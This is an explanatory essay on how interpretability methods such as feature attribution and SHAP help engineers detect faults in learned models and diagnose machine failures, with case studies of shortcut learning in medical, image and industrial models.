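# The role of interpretability in engineering reliability: fault detection, root-cause diagnosis and limits

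## Reliability, faults and explanations

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model behaves as it does. The term also covers methods for reaching that understanding. Interpretability matters most for learned models, whose rules are derived by a computer from examples rather than written by a programmer. An explanation is a human-readable statement or picture of why a model behaved as it did. Engineers who build or depend on learned models can use explanations to find defects in the model and to help trace failures to their causes. Both uses draw on domain knowledge, which is what experts know about a process independently of any model of it. For example, someone who knows pumps can notice that a model of pumps relies on the wrong information.

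In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) trained several models to label the condition of a pump in a petrochemical plant in the Gulf region as normal, early warning or critical alert. The models used readings of the pump's vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current. The researchers used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing. One model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, labelled every test case correctly. Should the engineer who runs the pump rely on it to warn of breakdowns?

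The researchers labelled the data themselves by comparing each reading with a fixed engineering limit and with the level that 95% of past readings stayed below. The model received the same readings as input, so its perfect score means that it recovered a comparison anyone could make by hand. No real reading crossed a fixed limit, so the researchers injected artificial readings roughly 15–35% above the limit, on one sensor at a time. The random forest still scored 99–100%. The labelling rule also flags only high readings, so falling flow or pressure, a common sign of a pump in trouble, counts as normal. A pump engineer would probably spot this gap at once, but no test that uses those labels can reveal it.

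### Reliability as a probability

Reliability has a narrower meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. *Reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the standards body the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. These conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only when the required performance, the conditions and the time interval are stated.

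The simplest version assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, λ. The probability of getting to time t without a failure is then

R(t) = exp(−λt).

With λ = 0.0001 failures per hour and t = 1,000 hours, R is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so about nine pumps in ten would run for six weeks without failing. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here 10,000 hours, but only about 37% of pumps would last that long, since exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. According to *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the formula suits the long middle stretch of a product's life, when neither early failures nor wear is a concern. Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* warns against using it for parts that wear out, such as ball bearings, so the formula is a rough first approximation for a pump with ageing bearings.

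A warning model changes this calculation by reducing the rate of breakdowns that come without warning. Suppose breakdowns would occur at the rate above, the model gives timely warning of 90% of them, and the staff act on every warning. Breakdowns without warning then occur at a tenth of that rate, and the chance of 1,000 hours without one rises from 0.905 to 0.990. If the model catches only half, the chance is 0.951. The engineer therefore needs to know what share of breakdowns the model catches in service, and a test estimates that share only as well as its conditions match the plant's.

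A model can therefore be accurate without being reliable. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Another of the pump models was 97–99% accurate on the real data because nearly all the readings were normal and it labelled them normal, but it missed every early warning for flow. An accurate model may also lack robustness if, for example, it works on the bearings now in the pump but is useless on their replacements. That makes it unreliable if the stated conditions include replacing bearings, as they do in any real plant.

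### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out reliability engineers' standard account of how systems fail. A failure is an event in which a system stops doing its required job. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until an input or condition activates them, and many errors never affect the system's external behaviour.

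When a learned model monitors a machine, the machine and the model can each have faults that lead to failure. A machine fault is a defect in the physical equipment, and a model fault is a defect in the learned model, such as reliance on an irrelevant signal.

| | In the pump | In the warning model |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A worn bearing | Reliance on quirks of the old bearings |
| Error | Growing vibration, with the pump still running | A low fault score for a worn replacement bearing |
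| Failure | The pump stops delivering | The model gives no warning |

The chains also connect, because Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The missing warning is therefore a fault in the plant's maintenance system.

Explanations can help with either chain. Matei, de Kleer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models*, imagine a model that predicts bearing failures in wind-turbine generators. An explanation might show that the model relies mostly on high-frequency components of the generator's current, which indicate shaft vibration, and engineers would then learn something about the machine. An explanation can also reveal problems in the model, since models pick up biases from their training data and may favour common faults over rare, possibly catastrophic ones. Engineers need domain knowledge to tell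 whether an explanation reflects the state of the machine or a flaw in the model. Heavy reliance on a temperature sensor, for example, could mean that a bearing is hot or that the model is responding to the weather.

The vocabulary is less settled than the table suggests. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" are not used consistently across standards, and adopts an international standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, which reverses the order above. In IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary for control engineers, an error is the difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one. Anyone comparing two incident reports should check which usage each follows.

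Finding a fault involves separate steps, which need different evidence. In Electropedia's 2015 entries, *fault detection* is the event by which the presence of a fault becomes apparent, and *fault localization* is identifying the faulty part at the level at which maintenance staff would deal with it. *Fault diagnosis* is identifying and characterizing the fault, and may include its location and cause. A failure's root cause is the earliest cause in the chain leading to it whose correction would prevent a recurrence. For example, a vibration alarm detects a fault in a pump, and further measurement may locate a worn bearing. If a misaligned shaft caused the wear, a new bearing will wear out too, so someone still has to find the misalignment.

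### Why learned models resist these methods

A model starts as a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs on a set of examples, the training set, are as close as possible to the known answers. Engineers hold back other examples, the test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new data. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights, which multiply the numbers passing through each layer. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability, concludes that no person can follow them from input to output.

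People don't write a neural network's rules, and they can't compare them line by line with a specification. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts neural networks with ordinary programs, where any difference between the actual and expected output indicates a bug. Nobody expects a neural network to classify everything correctly, so a wrong answer may be a symptom of a fault or a mistake that its users have agreed to tolerate.

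Developers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace their tests back to requirements, but formal requirements are hard to state for many learned components. *RBT4DNN* (2025) attributes this to their inputs, which are images or other sensor data with a very large number of values. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of which inputs are realistic. The common workaround is a specification that covers only small regions around the training examples. For example, one second of vibration data can contain 12,000 numbers, and engineers train a model to detect a worn bearing because they could not write down the pattern that marks one.

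However, developers cause some of this gap themselves. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many have abandoned requirements engineering, the practice of working out beforehand what a system must do, because they assume machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety requirements already exist across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and practitioners' expertise, though rarely as a complete specification. Both points seem to apply to the pump. Although no one could have specified every vibration pattern, someone could have written down that the model must flag a loss of flow. Better requirements would reduce the problem but not remove it because, as *Unsafe at any AUC* also points out, even a component that meets its specification can cause trouble in combination with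 others.

A single model fault can also affect many inputs, because the same parameters take part in every prediction. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise bearing faults from vibration, then kept each network fixed and changed only the test. The score was the probability that a network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, so 50% is guessing. The networks scored 100% on recordings of the training bearings under different loads, but 63% on bearings absent from the training set. With bearings from a second laboratory, the scores were 99% for repeat recordings of bearings in the training set and 54% for bearings outside it.

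The researchers then examined one of the networks and picked out the 15 internal features it weighted most heavily for each type of fault. These features took similar values in all recordings of the same bearing, whatever the load, but inconsistent values in other bearings with the same fault. The network had largely learned to recognise individual bearings. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but will not hold in use. In a plant, the flaw would not show until a mechanic fitted a new bearing, after which any diagnosis could be wrong.

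A better test exposed this failure. Examining the network's internals supplied a reason for it, which suggests training on more bearings, since more recordings of the same ones would only teach the network more about their quirks. Vieira and colleagues found that using more bearings helped even when the amount of training data stayed constant. Few researchers run the better test. Of 18 papers from 2025 that the team examined, none described keeping the test bearings separate from the training bearings, and all reported results above 94%.

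### Kinds of explanation

Some models are readable by design, such as a short decision tree or the labelling rule for the pump, whose blind spot is visible to anyone who reads it. *Methods Overview* would reserve the term "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if it applies to any. For models that cannot be read directly, engineers use post hoc explanation methods, which are applied after training. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes how accurately a model predicts from how accurately an explanation describes the model. A readable model needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, so it is preferable wherever it predicts well enough. Often it does not, and the engineer then depends on a post hoc explanation that may not describe the model accurately.

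Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as last night's alarm. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, such as which sensors it relies on over a year of data. *Methods Overview* recommends local methods for odd cases and bad individual errors, and global methods for most other work on improving a model. Because a global explanation describes an average, it can hide a fault that matters only on rare inputs.

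Feature attribution, a widely used kind of local explanation, assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. If the pump's warning score is 0.6 above its average, the shares might be +0.5 for vibration, +0.2 for temperature and −0.1 for flow. An engineer can compare these shares with the pattern expected from a failing pump. Several methods can compute them with little or no access to the model's internals.

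Other methods study activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Engineers can record every activation, but they are unlabeled, and the difficulty is working out what they represent. Vieira and colleagues studied activations when they compared features across bearings.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault removal, which reduces the number of faults, from fault forecasting, which estimates how many are present and what they are likely to do. Explanations look well suited to removal. An engineer who learns that a network recognises individual bearings has found a fault and has some idea how to fix it. Explanations look less suited to forecasting, because that discovery provides no estimate of λ and no limit on what else may be wrong with the network. The claim that needs testing is therefore that explanations raise the chance of finding and fixing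 faults but do not establish that none remain.

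## Detecting a model's faults with expert knowledge

Finding a model fault using an explanation takes four steps. First, the model gives an answer. Second, an explanation method, such as feature attribution, shows what the answer depended on. Third, a domain expert compares this with what they know about the process. Fourth, if the two don't match, the expert investigates, usually by changing the suspicious input to see whether the answer changes.

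Suppose a model classifies a bearing as failing, and the explanation shows that the prediction relied mostly on the hour of the day. An engineer would know that the hour doesn't make a bearing fail, so they would ask how the plant collected the data, and might learn that technicians ran the worn bearings only on the night shift. A test on held-out recordings would not have revealed this problem, because those recordings came from the same shifts.

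*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) describes a real case of this problem in a benchmark of machine-health data. In some of the datasets, the faults followed a shared schedule, so a model could score well by learning the schedule. A modeler could cause this unintentionally just by adding the hour and the day of the week as inputs, which building engineers do routinely. The paper concludes that only knowledge from outside the data can show whether a model fits the machine or the way people made the data.

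An accuracy test compares a model's answers with labels, so a model that gets the right answers from an irrelevant cue will pass as long as the test data contains that cue. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people. One way to detect it is to test on data from another source, as Vieira and colleagues did with bearings from a second laboratory. An explanation of the model's predictions can expose the problem before such data is available.

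Checking the dataset for spurious correlations is useful but doesn't replace examining the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. Showing that a model's activations reveal which hospital an image came from isn't enough either, since the model may ignore that information when it makes a prediction. Spurious correlations are still a concern, though. The review cites a test of 20 models on microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped images more by centre than by biology.

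### The asthma rule

In three older cases, experts used explanations to find faults. Engineers would not choose the same models today, but each team traced a strange explanation to its source.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, their AUC (the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The project also included a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

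Caruana remarked in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that people don't need medical training to find the rule odd. But it took doctors to explain it. When the team raised the rule at its next project meeting, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so serious a risk that patients with it usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was good enough to bring their death rate below average.

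The rule was therefore accurate for patients whom doctors had already treated, but using it to decide whom to treat would have been dangerous. A hospital that sent people with asthma home because of the model's predictions would have withdrawn the care that made the rule true. Evaluating the model on the test set could not expose this danger, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care, and if anything the rule improved the model's score.

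The team decided against the neural networks because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, it couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so look low-risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see it in that model and correct it by changing one weight.

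Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a model that is both readable and flexible. It adds up separate terms to get the log-odds of death:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for a pair of inputs. A doctor can inspect them all. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death, close to the average in this dataset. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one extra point raises an average patient's chance of death to about 23%. On the 4,352 test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so readability did not reduce accuracy here.

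The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause as for asthma. The curve for heart rate also looked strange, because whoever prepared the data had entered normal heart rates as zero, leaving no values between 40 and 120.

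Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation before editing the lung disease and chest pain terms, and they warned against reading any of the curves as cause and effect. Because the inputs are correlated, adding or removing one and retraining would change the other curves. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining might therefore be a poor repair, since the model could learn part of the same pattern from other inputs.

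### A tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on a public image-classification benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which is higher when a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

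The team then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels. In the heatmaps, the network's shares fell mainly on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's fell mainly on the lower left corner, where there was a photographer's tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when setting up the benchmark.

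The researchers checked this by editing pictures. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer stayed the same. The older classifier also labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

The tag can't account for the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had none. Many of the others came from show-jumping events, and for these the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles, which wouldn't help it recognise a horse in a field. It also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

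Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. This exposed a fault in the neural network. To make pictures square, the software had padded their edges, and the network was using the padding to help recognise aeroplanes. People had already inspected the heatmaps for all 20 categories and missed it.

### Hospital marks on COVID-19 X-rays

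In the first year of the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2021). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, groups tended to publish instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, so the team trained and audited hundreds of variants.

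As was common at the time, the training data combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites with 112,120 images of other patients from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, to tell which images came from COVID-19 patients.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps suggested a reason, since some highlighted the lungs, where the disease is, but others highlighted arrows, image corners, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

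To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and an image without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's log-odds as much, and only about four in 1,000 raised the second's as much. This test used a single pair of images, but the heatmaps had highlighted the letters in many others. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

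In this case a better accuracy test had already revealed that something was wrong, and the explanations supplied reasons. DeGrave and colleagues argue that the better test isn't enough either. A faulty model can pass a test at a new hospital if that hospital's data share the flaw. In the Spanish data, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in much the same way as in the training data, so a network that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy on those data. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

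### Recent cases

Researchers are still finding faults of this kind. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks trained on 990 brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it. Before training, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain. The networks were 81.6% accurate on average with this step and 71.1% without it, although results varied a good deal between training runs.

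The team then reduced the stripped scans to black and white, which removes nearly all the detail inside the brain. Accuracy hardly changed, and at one setting it was again 81.6%. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied on the brain outline created by the stripping software. Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect. The case seems less clear than the horse tag, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain and the outline may partly reflect that. A neurologist could reasonably call the outline a crude sign of disease. The networks would still depend on the stripping software, so a hospital that changed its software should expect problems.

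*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer engineering example. One of its models inspects photographs of manufactured products and raises an alarm when a photograph differs too much, pixel by pixel, from the most similar pictures of sound products. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.92. Heatmaps of what contributed to the model's output showed that most of the contribution came from the actual defects, but some came from the background. A further breakdown traced the background's contribution to very fine detail that has nothing to do with defects.

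That suggested the model might fail if photographs lost their fine detail. Software shrinks each photograph before inspection, and some methods of shrinking smooth this detail away. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to one of these methods, a change that improves the pictures and that a factory might make without much thought. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Without the fine detail, the model rated every photograph as more normal, so it no longer flagged many defective products. The explanation helped identify this harmful change among the many that an engineer could have tested.

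The same paper also examines a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose model that its developers had trained on a large collection of medical images. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall, but it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without the disease in the collection from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive cases. The general-purpose model was treating X-rays with similar text on them as similar. Developers build many classifiers on one such model, and each can inherit the fault.

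### When the expert is wrong

When an explanation does not match expert knowledge, the model may rely on the wrong thing, the explanation may misdescribe a sound model, or the expert may be mistaken about the process or not know enough about it.

Interventions help to tell these apart. If cutting out the tag had left the classifier's answer unchanged, the heatmap would have been suspect. The answer did change, so the classifier was using the tag, and the only remaining question was whether tags go with horses outside that collection of pictures. Answering that requires new data or an understanding of why the two went together. An expert can only test cues they recognise, so a correlation that nobody suspects may go undetected.

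The experts' objections were sound in the asthma, horse and X-ray cases, but experts can be wrong. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists could not do this and knew of no signs that would let them. An ophthalmologist reviewing the model would have had good grounds to suspect an artefact, just as a radiologist would with the X-ray letters.

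Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a similar model on photographs of nearly 85,000 people. It was 86.5% accurate on held-out photographs from the same study and 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital, which used a different camera. Much of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for these patients and 85.4% for the others in the hospital set. We would roughly expect this gap if the model relied on anatomy around the fovea, but it is hard to explain if the model relied on a quirk of the camera. For one photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the model predicted the genetic sex.

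The X-ray study showed that success at a second hospital is not proof. Stronger evidence comes from Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They used explanations of a trained network to form hypotheses about which features of the retina differ between the sexes, tested the hypotheses on new images, and then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had not known to look for these features, and they did no better at identifying sex from the images than chance or a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their performance improved by about 2.6 standard deviations.

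Ophthalmologists' knowledge is still incomplete, because the signs identified so far don't account for everything the models can do. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) lists several measurable differences. On average, women's retinas reflect more green and blue light, the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is more oval, and one of the arteries runs closer to the fovea. A simple model using features of this kind reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults, well short of 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

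Removing whatever ophthalmologists didn't recognise from the retina model would have removed a real signal. But a real signal can still be the wrong one to rely on. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks can also read a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If more men than women in the data had COVID-19, a network could use sex to improve its score without detecting any disease. Reviewers therefore need to understand the model's purpose as well as the biology. When they don't yet know whether a signal is appropriate, their decision to keep or remove it should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The pneumonia project was right to side with the doctors before there was proof, since the alternative was to risk patients' lives.

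### How much a review is worth

Since any of the three can be wrong, an expert review changes the probability of a fault without settling the matter. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 10% of models are faulty, and that a review flags 70% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
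| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 flagged models, 70 are faulty, so a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 28%. The reviewers catch most of the faults, but most flags are still false alarms because sound models are much more common than faulty ones. A flag is therefore better grounds for running an experiment than for scrapping the model. Suppose the engineers follow up every flag with an intervention, such as cutting out the tag and testing on new data, and that this confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. That leaves 63 faulty models and 18 sound ones, so a model with a confirmed flag has a 78% probability of being faulty.

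Of the 750 models with a clean review, 30 are faulty, so the probability of a fault falls from 10% to 4%. Some risk remains because the reviewers miss three faults in ten. That risk also depends heavily on how common faults are. In a field where half of all models are faulty, the same clean review would leave a 27% chance of a fault.

A second clean review would reduce the 4% to about 1.5%, but only if the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's. They probably wouldn't be, because two ophthalmologists who learned from the same textbooks and look at the same heatmap will tend to overlook the same things. The true figure would then be closer to 4%.

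## Explaining fault detectors in factories, plants and vehicles

Engineers who use a learned model to monitor a machine want an explanation of its output to expose faults in the model, and they also hope it will lead them to the fault in the machine. An alarm saves little time if the maintenance crew must still search a plant with hundreds of sensors for the cause.

Sensors record temperatures, pressures, flows or vibrations, and software cuts the recordings into short windows. The detector computes a score for each window and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. An attribution method then divides the score among the sensors. An engineer compares the largest shares with what they know about the plant, such as which pipes connect and which valve responds to which sensor, and decides what to inspect.

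An engineer is still needed because the reason for an alarm can differ from the cause of the fault. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, give the example of a computer-controlled cutting machine that overheats. An explanation of the alarm would highlight the temperature reading, but the cause might be a broken thermostat, a coolant problem or a clogged nozzle.

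### How SHAP divides an alarm among sensors

The best-known attribution method in this field is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It divides the alarm score among the sensor readings, using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who earned them together.

Suppose the detector has n inputs. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S keep their actual readings and the others take values from reference data, such as a month of normal operation. The share of input i is then

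φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

As the readings are revealed one at a time, the expected score can change. A sensor's share is the change when its reading is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three sensors, for example, each one comes first in a third of the orders, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3. The shares always add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score.

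The order in which readings are revealed matters when the score depends on their combination. Suppose a score is 1 if the temperature is high and the flow is low, and 0 otherwise, and that neither condition occurs in the reference data. When both conditions hold, revealing the first reading leaves the score at 0, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each sensor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.5.

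An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A chemical plant with 53 variables has about 9 quadrillion possible subsets of inputs, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

For a detector that is a weighted sum, the formula reduces to something an engineer can work out by hand. Let f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and let μⱼ be the average of input j. If the inputs are independent, fixing some of them does not affect the averages of the rest, so

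v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (inputs in S) + Σ wⱼμⱼ (all other inputs).

Adding input i to S replaces wᵢμᵢ with wᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same in every order, and therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

Each share is the weight times the deviation from the average. A temperature 8 degrees above average with a weight of 0.5 gets a share of 4.

Two other common methods are integrated gradients and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Integrated gradients moves the readings in small steps from a baseline, such as their averages, to their actual values, and adds up how much each sensor's change moves the score along the way. If the score is a weighted sum and the baseline is the averages, this gives the same shares as the formula above. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, records the detector's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results,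 with copies close to the original counting for more. The fitted weights are the explanation.

### Why the top-ranked sensor may not be the cause

Suppose the alarm score is 3 × flow + 1 × pressure, where both are deviations from normal, and the alarm sounds at 5. A leak shifts the pressure by 1 unit, and a controller that tries to hold the pressure steady responds by shifting the flow by 2 units. The score is now 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the alarm sounds, with flow contributing 6 and pressure 1. An engineer who started with the sensor that contributed most would inspect a working flow valve, even though the leak caused the flow to change.

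The attribution correctly accounts for the score, but reading it as a list of things to repair would be a mistake. Fixing the leak would return both readings to normal and remove all 7 points. Forcing the flow back to normal would remove 6 points and silence the alarm, but the plant would still be leaking.

This calculation treats flow and pressure as independent, and a controller makes sure that they aren't. Suppose that in the reference data the flow always shifts by 2 units for each unit of pressure, and that the software fills in a missing reading with the value it would expect from the known one. Either reading then implies the other, so whichever comes first accounts for the entire score:

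| | Flow revealed first | Pressure revealed first | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent: flow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Treated as independent: pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Treated as linked: flow | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Treated as linked: pressure | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in missing readings, so two engineers could get different rankings for the same alarm. Neither ranking would show which change came first.

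Controllers make misleading rankings likely because they keep one quantity steady by adjusting another, such as a valve's position. The better a controller works, the less the disturbed quantity changes and the more the valve moves.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural network that recognises preset faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a benchmark. The plant has 41 measured variables and 12 that the control system adjusts. For each fault, the team analysed the first 100 samples after it began.

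In one fault, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system fluctuates. The network recognised this fault with 99% accuracy. Integrated gradients gave the highest score to the valve that controls the cooling water (5.0 on a normalised scale), followed by the reactor temperature (4.3). SHAP reversed the order, scoring the reactor temperature at 5.7 and the valve at 4.0. Neither method could have ranked the true cause first, because the plant measures the cooling water's temperature only as it leaves the system.

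A process engineer could still use either ranking, since both point to the cooling system. But neither ranking would show whether the water was too warm, the valve was sticking or the reactor had stopped transferring heat properly, because the same few variables stood out for most faults that affect the reactor. The network could separate these faults only because its training data included labelled examples of each. For a new kind of fault, the engineer would have to work out the cause from the ranking and their knowledge of the plant.

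The two methods disagreed more when the composition of one feed varied. SHAP ranked the compressor's work first, while integrated gradients ranked the temperature of the water leaving the reactor's cooling system first. Measurements of what enters the reactor, which seem closest to the fault, scored below 0.5 with both methods. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative here because its top variables deviated further from normal, and they expect deviations to be largest near the cause. That reasoning is risky, because the largest deviation during the leak was the controller's response.

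The researchers knew the true causes because every fault was preset in the simulation. However, they judged for themselves whether the explanations were plausible, without asking plant engineers. They also averaged the shares over time, which removes the order of events, one of the best clues an engineer has.

### When the inputs leave out the cause

An attribution method can credit only the signals that the detector receives. This limit made the cooling-water fault awkward to explain, and it is more serious in a study of car software. *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch, 2026) presents a method to help engineers analyse test drives made before a car goes into production. People used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car with a six-cylinder engine, while software added noise, scaling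 errors or offsets to signals from the accelerator pedal sensor, the steering wheel angle sensor, the engine speed sensor or two of these at once. One neural network identified the type of fault and another its location, each with about 97% accuracy.

None of those three sensors is among the 24 signals the researchers list as the networks' inputs. The highest-ranked signals for locating faults were engine power and the flow through a pressure control valve. An engineer might connect engine power to the accelerator pedal, but the steering result is harder to explain. The network correctly located 88% of the faults in the steering sensor alone, even though most of the inputs describe fuel, air and exhaust.

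A steering fault may change how people drive, or the network may have learned to recognise individual drives, as the networks that Vieira and colleagues examined had learned to recognise individual bearings. Abboush and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows before dividing them into training and test sets, and for the location network, neighbouring windows shared 490 of their 500 time steps. If the researchers divided the windows at random, the test set contained near-copies of the training data. A test on new drives would show which explanation is right.

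The rankings also changed with the baseline. Engine power stood out with a zero baseline, while the car's target acceleration was more prominent with random baselines. The attributions were more useful for simplifying the network that locates faults. Keeping only the ten highest-ranked signals cut its training time from 6.4 hours to 1.5, while its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. The researchers knew the true location of each fault because they had injected it, but no test engineers evaluated the explanations.

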